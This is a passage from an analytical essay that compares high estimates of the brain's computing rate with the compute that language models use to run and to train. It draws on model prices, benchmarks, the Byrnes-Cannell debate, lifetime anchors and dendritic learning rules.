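| Half of the price went to profit and other costs | 4 × 10^17 |
| The GPUs averaged a third of their peak | 3 × 10^17 |
| Newer GPUs cost $4 an hour and perform 5 × 10^15 low-precision FLOP/s | 2 × 10^18 |

Several reasonable changes would raise the ceiling above 10^18, so we can't conclude from the price alone that the team ran below every high brain estimate. No plausible change would bring it near 10^21. The ceiling is also an average, so the team may have used more at busy moments, and it excludes the mathematical software that the agents ran on separate computers.

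The true rate was probably much lower. Anthropic describes another project that used the same model to develop an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. That project also cost about $100,000 and took about a week, and the model wrote a billion tokens, or roughly 1,650 a second. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, but with a trillion active parameters, writing at that rate would take 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The price method, with its original assumptions, gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the same week, a hundred times higher.

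The similar price suggests that the HAWK agents wrote about as much, or some 4,600 tokens a second. That takes about 10^16 FLOP/s, or 10^17 if they also read ten new tokens for each one they wrote. A model three times the assumed size would need three times as much compute. I guess that the team used between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP/s, but the price supports only the upper limit.

### How large the gaps are

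The table below compares each system with brain estimates of 10^18, 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Each gap is the brain estimate divided by the system's rate. The models' rates are for ten tokens a second, about three times as fast as a person speaks, and leave out attention. At 100 tokens a second, all the models' gaps would be ten times smaller. GPT-4's rate uses the leaked number of active parameters, while Grok 4's counts all of its roughly 3 trillion parameters as active, which probably makes its gaps too small. The HAWK row gives the ceiling for the whole team at $2 per GPU-hour.

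| System | Training FLOP | FLOP per token | FLOP/s | Gap to 10^18 | Gap to 10^21 | Gap to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^11 | 3.5 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^5 | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^12 |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | about 6 × 10^11 | about 6 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^11 | 8.1 × 10^12 | 1 × 10^5 | 1 × 10^8 | 1 × 10^12 |
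| A.X K2 | about 2 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^10 | 6.6 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 × 10^23 per trillion tokens | 9.8 × 10^10 | 9.8 × 10^11 | 1 × 10^6 | 1 × 10^9 | 1 × 10^13 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | at most 6 × 10^12 | at most 6 × 10^13 | at least 2 × 10^4 | at least 2 × 10^7 | at least 2 × 10^11 |
| HAWK team | undisclosed | undisclosed | at most 8 × 10^17 | at least 1.2 | at least 1,200 | at least 1.2 × 10^7 |

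## What have language models done at that compute, and what does it leave out?

The gaps between language models' compute and high estimates of the brain's matter only if the models do work that takes people a good deal of brainpower. Developers keep the sizes of the models with the most impressive results secret, so it helps to start with a slightly weaker model whose size is public.

### A model of known size

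In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose weights anyone can download. 问舟 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token. Excluding attention, it therefore needs about 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token, three fifths of what GPT-3 needs. Artificial Analysis independently measured its speed at 77 tokens a second (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which takes 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running it at the speed of human speech would take about 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

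Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of realistic programming tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent.

Companies choose which results to announce, and K3.1 Pro does less well on other measures. Agent Arena rates models by how real users' sessions go, for instance whether users complain or confirm that a task is finished. 问舟 reports that after more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among models with public weights but 13th overall. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December K3.1 Pro had a combined-index score that the best proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. So we know the compute per token of a model about three months behind the best publicly available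 ones, which is close enough for this purpose.

Artificial Analysis also reports that K3.1 Pro wrote 150 million tokens while taking the full suite of ten evaluations, which cover programming, scientific questions and office work. A person speaking without a break would need more than 500 days to say that much, but the model used only 3 × 10^19 FLOP to write it. A brain running at 10^18 FLOP/s would do the same amount of arithmetic in half a minute, and one running at 10^21 FLOP/s would do it in three hundredths of a second. These figures leave out the instructions, files and test results that the model had to read. If it read ten tokens for each one it wrote, the time for the faster brain rises to about a third of a second.

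### The strongest models

For models of undisclosed size, the price per token sets a ceiling on compute, as the price of the HAWK attack did. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens written by Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest model on general release. At $2 per GPU-hour, $40 pays for 20 hours on a chip that performs at most 10^15 FLOP/s, which comes to at most 7 × 10^13 FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, one copy of the model would use at most 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

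The same calculation for K3.1 Pro, which is priced at $10 per million tokens, gives a ceiling of 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP per token, nearly 90 times what it really uses. If the ceiling for Fable 5.2 is too high by the same factor, Fable 5.2 needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a little more than twice as much as GPT-3. This is only a guess, because Anthropic's profit margin may well differ from Moonshot's.

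The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

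METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with answers that a program can check.

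A brain running at 10^21 FLOP/s does about 10^26 FLOP in 27 hours. Renting GPUs to do that much arithmetic would cost about $54 million at $2 per GPU-hour, even if every chip ran at full speed. Nobody spends anything like this on one attempt at a 27-hour task. For a brain running at 10^18 FLOP/s, the cost would be $54,000, which is still a lot for one attempt but not absurd.

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the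 approach for much of the way, so the proof also relied on human thinking.

Anthropic has not published the compute behind the proof. If a line takes 15 tokens, Claude discarded a thousand tokens for each one it kept, and the model uses no more compute per token than the ceiling for Fable 5.2, the total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At Fable 5.2's prices, the tokens would cost $10 million. A brain at 10^21 FLOP/s would do as much arithmetic in five hours. At 10^18 FLOP/s it would need about seven months, which is a believable length of time for a mathematician to spend on a hard problem, though past attempts suggest this one would take longer. These very generous assumptions could therefore close the gap between the model's compute and that of a brain at 10^18 FLOP/s, but they still leave a huge gap at 10^21.

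### Work the models still do badly

In the same month, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although they score roughly the same on Epoch's benchmark index. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

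*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the previous round, suggests why benchmark results look so much better. Benchmark designers often prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model for the test. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context for itself and use several tools. These differences are a reason to discount K3.1 Pro's 65.7 percent somewhat as well.

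METR found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Someone who believes a high estimate could say that the brain uses its extra computation for exactly this missing judgement. The tests can't rule that out, because they don't show whether a model failed for lack of FLOP/s or for lack of the right training. But training is at least part of the cause. K3.1 Pro is an earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning and with some of its attention layers replaced by a kind that needs less computation. According to 问舟, its rating in Agent Arena rose from 0.9 to 5.1 percent above the average model, and its success at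 running commands went from below average to first among open models. So the model got better at long, messy tasks while its arithmetic per token, if anything, fell. It may have written more tokens per task, but that would raise the total computation for a task, not the rate.

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which is also where the models are strongest. If a shortage of FLOP/s caused their weaknesses, we would expect them to be worst at the tasks that take people the most mental effort. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would surely take more effort than picking out the key finding in a set of results.

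### Dividing by the share of the brain

None of this addresses the more basic objection that a brain also sees, hears, moves a body and keeps track of other people. Perhaps we should compare a language model only with the part of the brain that handles language.

Carlsmith calls the general approach the functional method. Take a part of the brain whose job an artificial system already does, and scale up:

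whole-brain FLOP/s = the system's FLOP/s ÷ the share of the brain that does the same job.

The estimates based on the retina used this method. For language, the obvious candidates are Broca's area and Wernicke's area, which neurologists have long associated with producing and understanding speech. Together they take up about three of the roughly 50 regions, called Brodmann areas, in a standard map of the cortex, or 6 percent. This figure is crude because Brodmann areas differ in size, Broca's and Wernicke's areas also do other things, such as controlling the muscles used in speech, and other parts of the cortex help with language.

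Six percent of 10^21 FLOP/s is 6 × 10^19, which is nearly 90 million times the rate of K3.1 Pro at speaking speed and 50 million times that of GPT-3. At the bottom of the high range, 6 percent of 10^18 is 6 × 10^16, still almost 90,000 times K3.1 Pro's rate. These ratios hold if the cortex does all of the brain's computing. If it does only half, they are half as large.

The objection is correct, but it narrows the gap by a factor of only about 17. To close the whole gap with an estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, the model would have to be doing the work of less than a billionth of the brain. The seven-layer surrogate network that imitates one cortical cell uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so K3.1 Pro at speaking speed does as much arithmetic as 35 such surrogates, and a person uses more than 35 neurons to write a working program.

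A larger share makes the gap wider, which people sometimes get the wrong way round. Writing software or proving a theorem takes planning, memory and abstract reasoning as well as language, and these probably involve much of the cortex. If so, we should divide the model's compute by a larger number, and the estimate for the whole brain comes out lower:

| Share of the brain that does the model's job | Estimate from K3.1 Pro at speaking speed (FLOP/s) | Estimate at 77 tokens a second (FLOP/s) |
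|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 7 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| 6 percent | 1.1 × 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^14 |
| 50 percent | 1.4 × 10^12 | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| All of it | 7 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^13 |

Comparing the models with only 6 percent of the cortex suits fluent speech, but it is inconsistent to use that share while citing their mathematics as evidence of how much they can do. Harder achievements such as mathematics should be compared with the larger share.

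The choice of system affects the estimate more than the choice of share. A hundred agents working at once do far more than one person's language areas, so the 6 percent share is too small for them. Such a team can use around 10^17 FLOP/s, and dividing that by 6 percent would give 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is inside the high range.

Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than his count of spikes and synapses. He worries that the artificial system may not fully do the brain region's job, that we may not know what that job is, and that the region may be unlike the rest of the brain. The last worry is serious for the retina but milder for language, since the cortex has a broadly similar layered structure throughout. The first two apply fully to language. Language areas also learn new words from a few examples and adjust speech to the listener's facial expressions, and no one knows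 how much of their capacity these abilities use. But if the true figure were 10^21, the functional method's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of tens of millions.

### Byrnes and Cannell on the cost of GPT-3

Two AI researchers, Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, have argued about whether GPT-3 uses more or less computation than the brain's language areas. The argument began with Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Byrnes uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought there was a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a card that performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run such a system at human speed, given the right algorithm.

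Cannell thought that training such a system would take about a thousand GPUs, and that running a model with as many synapses as the brain would take about a hundred. He attributed both numbers to memory requirements rather than arithmetic. In his view, the brain spreads its knowledge over some 10^14 synapses so that each step of thought has to use only a few of them. A language model stores its knowledge in far fewer numbers but must use all of them for every token. Compressing a brain's memory to fit on one GPU would therefore require more arithmetic.

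Byrnes replied that if this were right, the brain should get much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He tested it with a rough sum:

- Suppose the cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of it does the sort of work GPT-3 does. That part runs at 10^13 FLOP/s.
- Suppose a thought takes 0.3 seconds. The language part then spends 3 × 10^12 FLOP on it.
- Byrnes put a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, which makes GPT-3 ten times cheaper.

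In the comments, Cannell objected to the numbers. He estimated that the double pass takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP. He thought the brain might run at only 10^13 FLOP/s, in which case the language areas would use 3 × 10^11 FLOP on a thought. At 10^14 FLOP/s, they would use ten times that. He concluded that in either case the double pass and the thought take about the same amount of compute, within the uncertainty.

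Cannell is closer on the compute for the forward and backward passes combined. The usual rules give 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token for GPT-3's forward pass and twice that for the backward pass, or about 10^12 in total. Byrnes's figure is roughly right for the forward pass alone, which is all that a trained model needs to run. One token every 0.3 seconds is also about the speed of speech, so his factor of ten still holds for a model that is generating text without learning.

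What matters more here is how small the disagreement is. With a tenth of the brain, 0.3 seconds and 10^12 FLOP for GPT-3, different brain estimates give:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Language areas per thought (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3's double pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 × 10^11 | about a third |
| 10^14 | 3 × 10^12 | 3 times |
| 10^18 | 3 × 10^16 | 30,000 times |
| 10^21 | 3 × 10^19 | 30 million times |

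Byrnes and Cannell were arguing about the first two rows, and neither defended anything like the last two. Cannell did suggest that a GPU would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to run a model of the whole brain, but because of how GPUs work rather than how much the brain computes. GPUs are fast only at multiplying full grids of numbers, and most of the brain's possible connections don't exist, so at least nine of every ten entries in the grid would be zero. Updating 10^15 entries a hundred times a second takes 10^17 operations, most of them multiplications by zero.

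They also disagreed about whether the comparison is fair. Cannell considered it settled that language models and the brain's language areas compute mostly the same thing, and cited experiments in which the activity inside a model predicts recordings from people's brains as they read or listen. Byrnes wasn't persuaded. He imagined that the visual cortex was a convolutional network but scientists had only invented a simpler kind of network. They would still find similar features in similar layers and wrongly announce a match. This is a good objection to Cannell's claim about how the brain works. It is a weaker objection to the functional method, which needs the two systems to do the same job, but not in the same way.

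Byrnes admitted that GPT-3 and the brain's language areas accomplish only "vaguely comparable" amounts of thinking. GPT-3 was a worse writer and reasoner than most educated adults. K3.1 Pro is much better than GPT-3 at both and uses less arithmetic per token, so the same calculation today would favour the machine more.

### Sight, movement and speed

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done with a computer. This definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people. Perhaps the brain uses most of its computing power for those, and the intellectual work that people find hard takes little more.

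Chess gives this idea some support. In a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, Paul Christiano said a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" is enough to play chess much better than any person. In a rough check, Byrnes compared a superhuman chess network, which needs fewer than 50 million parameters, with a honey bee, which has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better. Language models' success at mathematics might therefore mean that mathematics is more like chess than we supposed.

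Vision is the best place to test the idea, since there are measurements. Carlsmith gives about 10^10 FLOP for ResNet-152, a widely used image classifier, to name the object in one picture. Its pictures have about 50,000 pixels. With about a million output neurons in each retina, the two eyes together supply about 40 times as much detail. At 60 pictures a second, which is generous, the total is

10^10 × 40 × 60 = 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

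Besides naming objects, people use vision to judge distance, follow movement and notice what has changed. If all of that took a thousand times as much computation as naming objects, vision would need 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18 percent of the whole cortex, so scaling up to the whole cortex gives 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Several generous allowances bring the estimate within a factor of ten of the bottom of the high range, but it is still several thousand times too low for 10^21.

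Newer language models offer another comparison, because many of them process pictures with the same network that handles text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes K3, the model underlying K3.1 Pro, as having built-in vision. If each picture became a thousand tokens and the model processed ten pictures a second, it would use 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That much computation is feasible, though this would be a very inefficient way to process vision, and K3.1 Pro could not process pictures that fast on the hardware that gives its usual 77 tokens a second.

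The compute needed for movement is harder to estimate. Moonshot AI describes a test in which K3.1 Pro improved a program that controls how a simulated human body with 402 muscle components walks. At first the body collapsed within seconds; after 167 rounds of work it walked for 11.2 seconds. Any healthy four-year-old can walk for longer, and Moonshot does not report how much compute the walking program itself used.

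The number of muscles gives some idea of what a high estimate would involve. If the brain sent a new command to each of 400 muscles a thousand times a second, which is much faster than it really can, it would send 400,000 commands a second. If movement accounted for 10^21 FLOP/s, each command would take 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP, as much as K3.1 Pro uses to write 12,000 tokens, or about 9,000 words. A small output can require a lot of computation, so this doesn't prove that movement needs little compute. But it is very hard to see why the brain would need that much for one command to one muscle.

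The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons and helps to coordinate movement, but modelling all of its granule cells takes less than 10^17 FLOP/s. Byrnes thinks that the cerebellum exists mainly to make up for how slowly signals travel along nerves. If he is right, a robot with fast wires could do without much of it.

The remaining difference is speed. A brain has to react to a falling glass in a fraction of a second, while models can often take their time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at 72.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen and operating it, and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings. Many office workers would be quicker. Making a model ten times faster takes about ten times as many FLOP/s, provided that the work can be split up, so matching human speed might well take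 ten or even a hundred times as many FLOP/s, but not a hundred million times as many. If Astra used 10^13 FLOP/s for those 40 minutes, the same arithmetic at 10^21 FLOP/s would take 24 millionths of a second, far less time than any office worker would need.

All of these comparisons use trained models, whose weights stay fixed while they run, whereas a brain keeps changing its synapses as it sees, moves and talks. A brain also learns language from far fewer words than any of these models needed.

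## Could the brain's extra computation be spent on learning?

The best reply in defense of high estimates is that the brain keeps learning while it works. Someone who defends a high estimate can accept that a trained model writes good software at 10^13 FLOP/s and still argue that the comparison leaves out learning, the brain's largest use of computation.

### A lifetime of computation

A fairer test might compare all the arithmetic in a model's training with all the arithmetic a brain does while growing up. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, calls the brain's total the lifetime anchor. She uses it as one guide to how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. The total is the brain's rate of computation multiplied by 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*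 (2021), Byrnes calls 30 years overkill because the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults. Using 15 years instead would only halve the total.

The table divides the brain's total by the compute used to train each model. A number below one means training the model used more compute than the brain. The last column uses 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which Epoch AI's growth trend implies for a training run at the end of 2026.

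| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brain's total in 30 years (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with a run on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 3,000 | 50 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 3 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^4 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 10^25 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^6 |

At 10^18 FLOP/s, a person's brain would do about twice as much arithmetic in 30 years as Grok 4's training took, and a fifth as much as a training run that followed the trend in compute. Training compute therefore gives almost no reason to doubt an estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s.

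The gap is much wider in running rates than in total computation. A brain at 10^18 FLOP/s runs 300,000 times as fast as GPT-3 at ten tokens a second, but its total over 30 years is only 3,000 times that of GPT-3's training. The gap shrinks because training does so much computation in a few weeks or months. GPT-3's training took as much arithmetic as writing ten tokens a second for 2,800 years, about 90 times the brain's 30 years. For Grok 4, comparing totals instead of rates shrinks the gap by a factor of more than 8,000.

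The gap is still enormous at the top of the range. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have room for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the site would need about 18 years to do 10^30 FLOP and about 180,000 years to do 10^34.

If the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, the result depends on which model it is compared with. If only 6 percent of the brain does what a language model does, the gap falls from a factor of about 50,000 to 3,000 for GPT-4, and from 200 to 12 for a training run on trend. A factor of 12 is too small to mean much in a comparison this rough. The training totals exclude experiments before the final run, which seems fair because those experiments are more like evolution than like one person's childhood.

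Training totals also can't refute the learning claim directly, because the models did not learn from similar experience. At Cotra's rates of 2.5 words a second for speech and four for reading, a person who listened or read nonstop for 30 years would take in at most four billion words. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned from 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words. Nobody has shown how much computation a machine would need to learn as much as a person does from as little text.

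### Is the brain's total a good guide to what learning requires?

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent. She also multiplied the brain's total by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human inventions usually take far more energy to make than their natural counterparts. Byrnes objects that this counts the same inefficiency twice, because the brain's total, measured in FLOP, is already an estimate of the work a computer would have to do. He thinks the factor should be below one. For example, if 30 neurons send a wave of activity around a loop, a programmer who understood the circuit could replace it with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

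Byrnes seems right about the double counting. But Cotra also argued that many models already need far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Byrnes answers this only by assuming that someone will discover how the brain learns and that the method will differ greatly from today's. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, similarly corrects the brain's running rate, raising it from 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year to 10^24 because brains are so efficient. Even the corrected figure is only about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

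Another of Cotra's calculations could be used to support a high estimate. She imagined a neural network that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and extrapolated how much data it would take to train it. Her median estimates of the training compute lie between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. A brain running at 10^16 FLOP/s does only 10^25 FLOP in 30 years, but one running at 10^22 FLOP/s does 10^31, the low end of her range. Perhaps people learn so much because their brains do that much computation.

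This argument's weakness is that it extrapolates from the learning methods of 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which looks back at the forecast, reports that better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra expected gains of about 30 percent a year. If the faster rate held for five years, learning what GPT-3 learned would take about 10^21 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^23. The rate differs a lot between tasks, so this is only an illustration. Still, a requirement that falls so quickly reflects the methods in use more than how much computation learning needs.

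### What the models inherit from people

Models train on text that contains the results of human thought, an advantage that the lifetime comparison leaves out. A mathematician may spend years on a ten-page proof, and a model trained on those pages doesn't have to repeat the search. Cotra describes how a company could automate customer service by training a model on internet text and then on transcripts of its own representatives. The representatives have already found out which answers satisfy customers, and the model learns to give similar ones.

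The amount of work that GPT-3 inherited from human writers could be huge. Its 300 billion training tokens are about 225 billion words. At one word a second, about a good typing speed, people would need some 7,000 years to type them. If their brains ran at 10^15 FLOP/s, they would use 2 × 10^26 FLOP during the typing alone, about 700 times GPT-3's training compute. At 10^21 FLOP/s they would use 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is more than the difference between GPT-3's training compute and that of a human lifetime. People also usually spend longer thinking about what they write than typing it.

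So the fact that a model can be trained on text with relatively little computation doesn't show that a brain could have produced the same knowledge with little computation. However, people inherit knowledge too. A child doesn't rediscover calculus, and the total computation its brain does in a lifetime leaves out all the thinking done by its teachers and the people who wrote its books. Models can inherit more because they read far more, but this is a difference of degree.

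Inheritance also can't explain why the finished model needs so little computation to run. A table of logarithms that took years to calculate can be consulted in a moment, but it is useless for a number that isn't in it and can't be worked out from its neighbours. A model that writes a new program or proves an open conjecture can't look up the answer. It may have learned the methods from people, but it must do the arithmetic of applying them to the new problem while it runs.

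Most of a model's skill may be stored knowledge, with little reasoning left to do. Experts also rely heavily on what they already know. If stored knowledge lets a machine do hard work with little computation, then the work doesn't require 10^21 FLOP/s of any machine that has the knowledge. The claim that these tasks require that much computation is therefore doubtful even if models rely mostly on stored knowledge.

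Qwen3-8B shows that a model can take a lot of computation to train but little to run. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts its training at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times GPT-3's total and more than a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 30 years. But Qwen3-8B has only eight billion parameters, so running it takes about a twentieth as much arithmetic per token as running GPT-3.

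### Dendrites that help synapses learn

If the brain spends most of its computation on learning, its elaborate neurons may be part of the reason. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (August 2026), von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues argued that dendrites matter above all because they signal to synapses how to change. The researchers point out that work equating a neuron with a deep network explains why dendrites are useful but not why a brain would need them. If anything, that work suggests a brain could do without them, since networks of simple artificial units can do the same things.

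Those artificial networks learn by backpropagation, the backward pass of training, which poses two problems for a brain:

- To calculate the error of a unit in a lower layer, the program multiplies the errors in the layer above by the same weights that carried the signal upwards. A biological synapse passes signals in one direction and has no obvious way to make its strength known to a separate feedback path.
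- The errors become available only after the signal has passed through the whole network. By then a brain's neurons may already be responding to something else.

Simpler learning rules avoid these problems but achieve less. A Hebbian rule changes a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. Adding a chemical signal for reward or surprise helps, but such signals are too slow and widespread to indicate how each synapse contributed to an error.

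Dendrites offer a way out because their voltage can differ from that of the cell body. In a model that Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn published in 2014, the dendrite predicts what the cell body should do, and other synapses deliver a teaching signal straight to the cell body. The dendrite's synapses then change by

ΔW = η × [φ(u) − φ(v*)] × r.

Here u is the voltage of the cell body, v* is the voltage it would have without the teaching signal, φ converts a voltage into a firing rate, r is the firing rate of the input, and η sets the speed of learning. All the information the rule needs is available inside the cell. Suppose the teaching signal makes the cell fire ten times a second, while the dendrite's prediction is six. The difference is four, so synapses with active inputs grow stronger and those with silent inputs stay the same. Once the prediction reaches ten, the synapses stop changing.

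In larger models of this kind, error signals from higher areas arrive at a separate compartment of the dendrite, and the network comes close to what backpropagation achieves. Von Hünerbein and colleagues conclude that dendritic compartments are necessary for powerful learning that uses only local information and doesn't have to stop between steps.

A computer has neither problem. Its program can read any weight in either direction, store the activity of every unit, and hold back the next input until it has calculated the errors. If they are right, neurons are complex partly because they have to solve problems that digital hardware doesn't have, and a computer could learn the same things with point neurons. They also say that brain-like chips needn't copy biology's limits.

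The argument is plausible but unproven. Von Hünerbein and colleagues mostly review models that use smooth firing rates instead of real spikes. They acknowledge that a cell could also keep an error signal separate through its calcium level, or by learning in alternating phases, as some models do with waking and sleep. They doubt that these alternatives could do as much, but that question is still open.

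Their argument also accounts for only a few compartments per neuron, and a model with two or three takes little computation. They speculate that a more finely divided dendritic tree could keep errors from different senses or contexts apart. These finer divisions might explain more of the complexity that makes human neurons hard to imitate, but they don't estimate how much computation the divisions would add.

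### How many FLOP/s could learning add?

The Urbanczik-Senn rule needs little arithmetic. The neuron's error is the same for all the synapses on the dendrite, so each synapse needs only one multiplication and one addition to update its weight. If synapses update when a spike arrives, the whole brain needs 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If they update every millisecond, it needs 2 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which reaches the bottom of the high range.

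Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, the same as for the synapse's ordinary signalling. Learning a new task is itself something brains do, so he could not leave it out. He bases the allowance partly on how much arithmetic various theories of learning would need:

| Way of learning | Computation |
|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | 3 to 5 FLOP per synaptic update |
| Gradient descent, as in backpropagation | About twice that of a network that doesn't learn |
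| Random changes, kept if they bring reward | Less than gradient descent, but probably needs more data than people get |
| Synapses with several interacting internal variables | Perhaps 2 to 30 times that of a network with one number per synapse |
| Methods that also use the curvature of the error | Very large, and grows faster than the network |

Only the last of these could easily lead to a very high estimate. Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses it, and Paul Christiano thought that extremely implausible.

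Many changes in the brain are slow, which also suggests that learning needs only a modest amount of computation. Adult brains add at most a few hundred new neurons a day by most of the counts Carlsmith found, and over two weeks adult mice replaced only 3 to 5 percent of the small spines on which many synapses sit. But slow changes can depend on fast events. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to differences of a few milliseconds between spikes, so a program simulating them may have to update their chemistry much more often than their strength changes.

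Energy use gives a rougher check. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy. The rest has to cover learning and the cells' other needs. If signalling needs 10^15 FLOP/s and learning raises the total to 10^21, learning does a million times as much computation with less energy. Carlsmith warns that energy use need not correspond to FLOP/s, but a factor of a million is hard to believe.

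The next table shows how much arithmetic learning would need at each synapse to produce a high estimate on its own. It assumes 10^15 synapses that each receive one spike a second, the top of Carlsmith's range. With fewer synapses or spikes, the required amounts would be higher.

| Total for learning (FLOP/s) | FLOP per arriving spike | FLOP per synapse per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 1 |
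| 10^21 | 10^6 | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | 10^10 | 10^7 |

An estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s is quite possible if synapses need constant updating. An estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s would require 1,000 FLOP per synapse every millisecond, even for synapses that have received no input for several seconds.

We get a similar answer from language models. If GPT-3 learned from every token as it wrote, its computing rate would only triple, to about 10^13 FLOP/s at ten tokens a second. Perhaps a brain gets more out of each word by going over it many times. GPT-3 would have to go over every token 100,000 times to use 10^18 FLOP/s this way, and 100 million times to use 10^21.

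The amount a person learns also seems too small to need that much computation. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, far fewer than it has synapses. At 10^21 FLOP/s, 30 years of computation would be 10^19 FLOP per bit. If GPT-3 stores just one bit per parameter, its training took about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per bit, roughly five million times less. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would use only about six times as much per bit as GPT-3.

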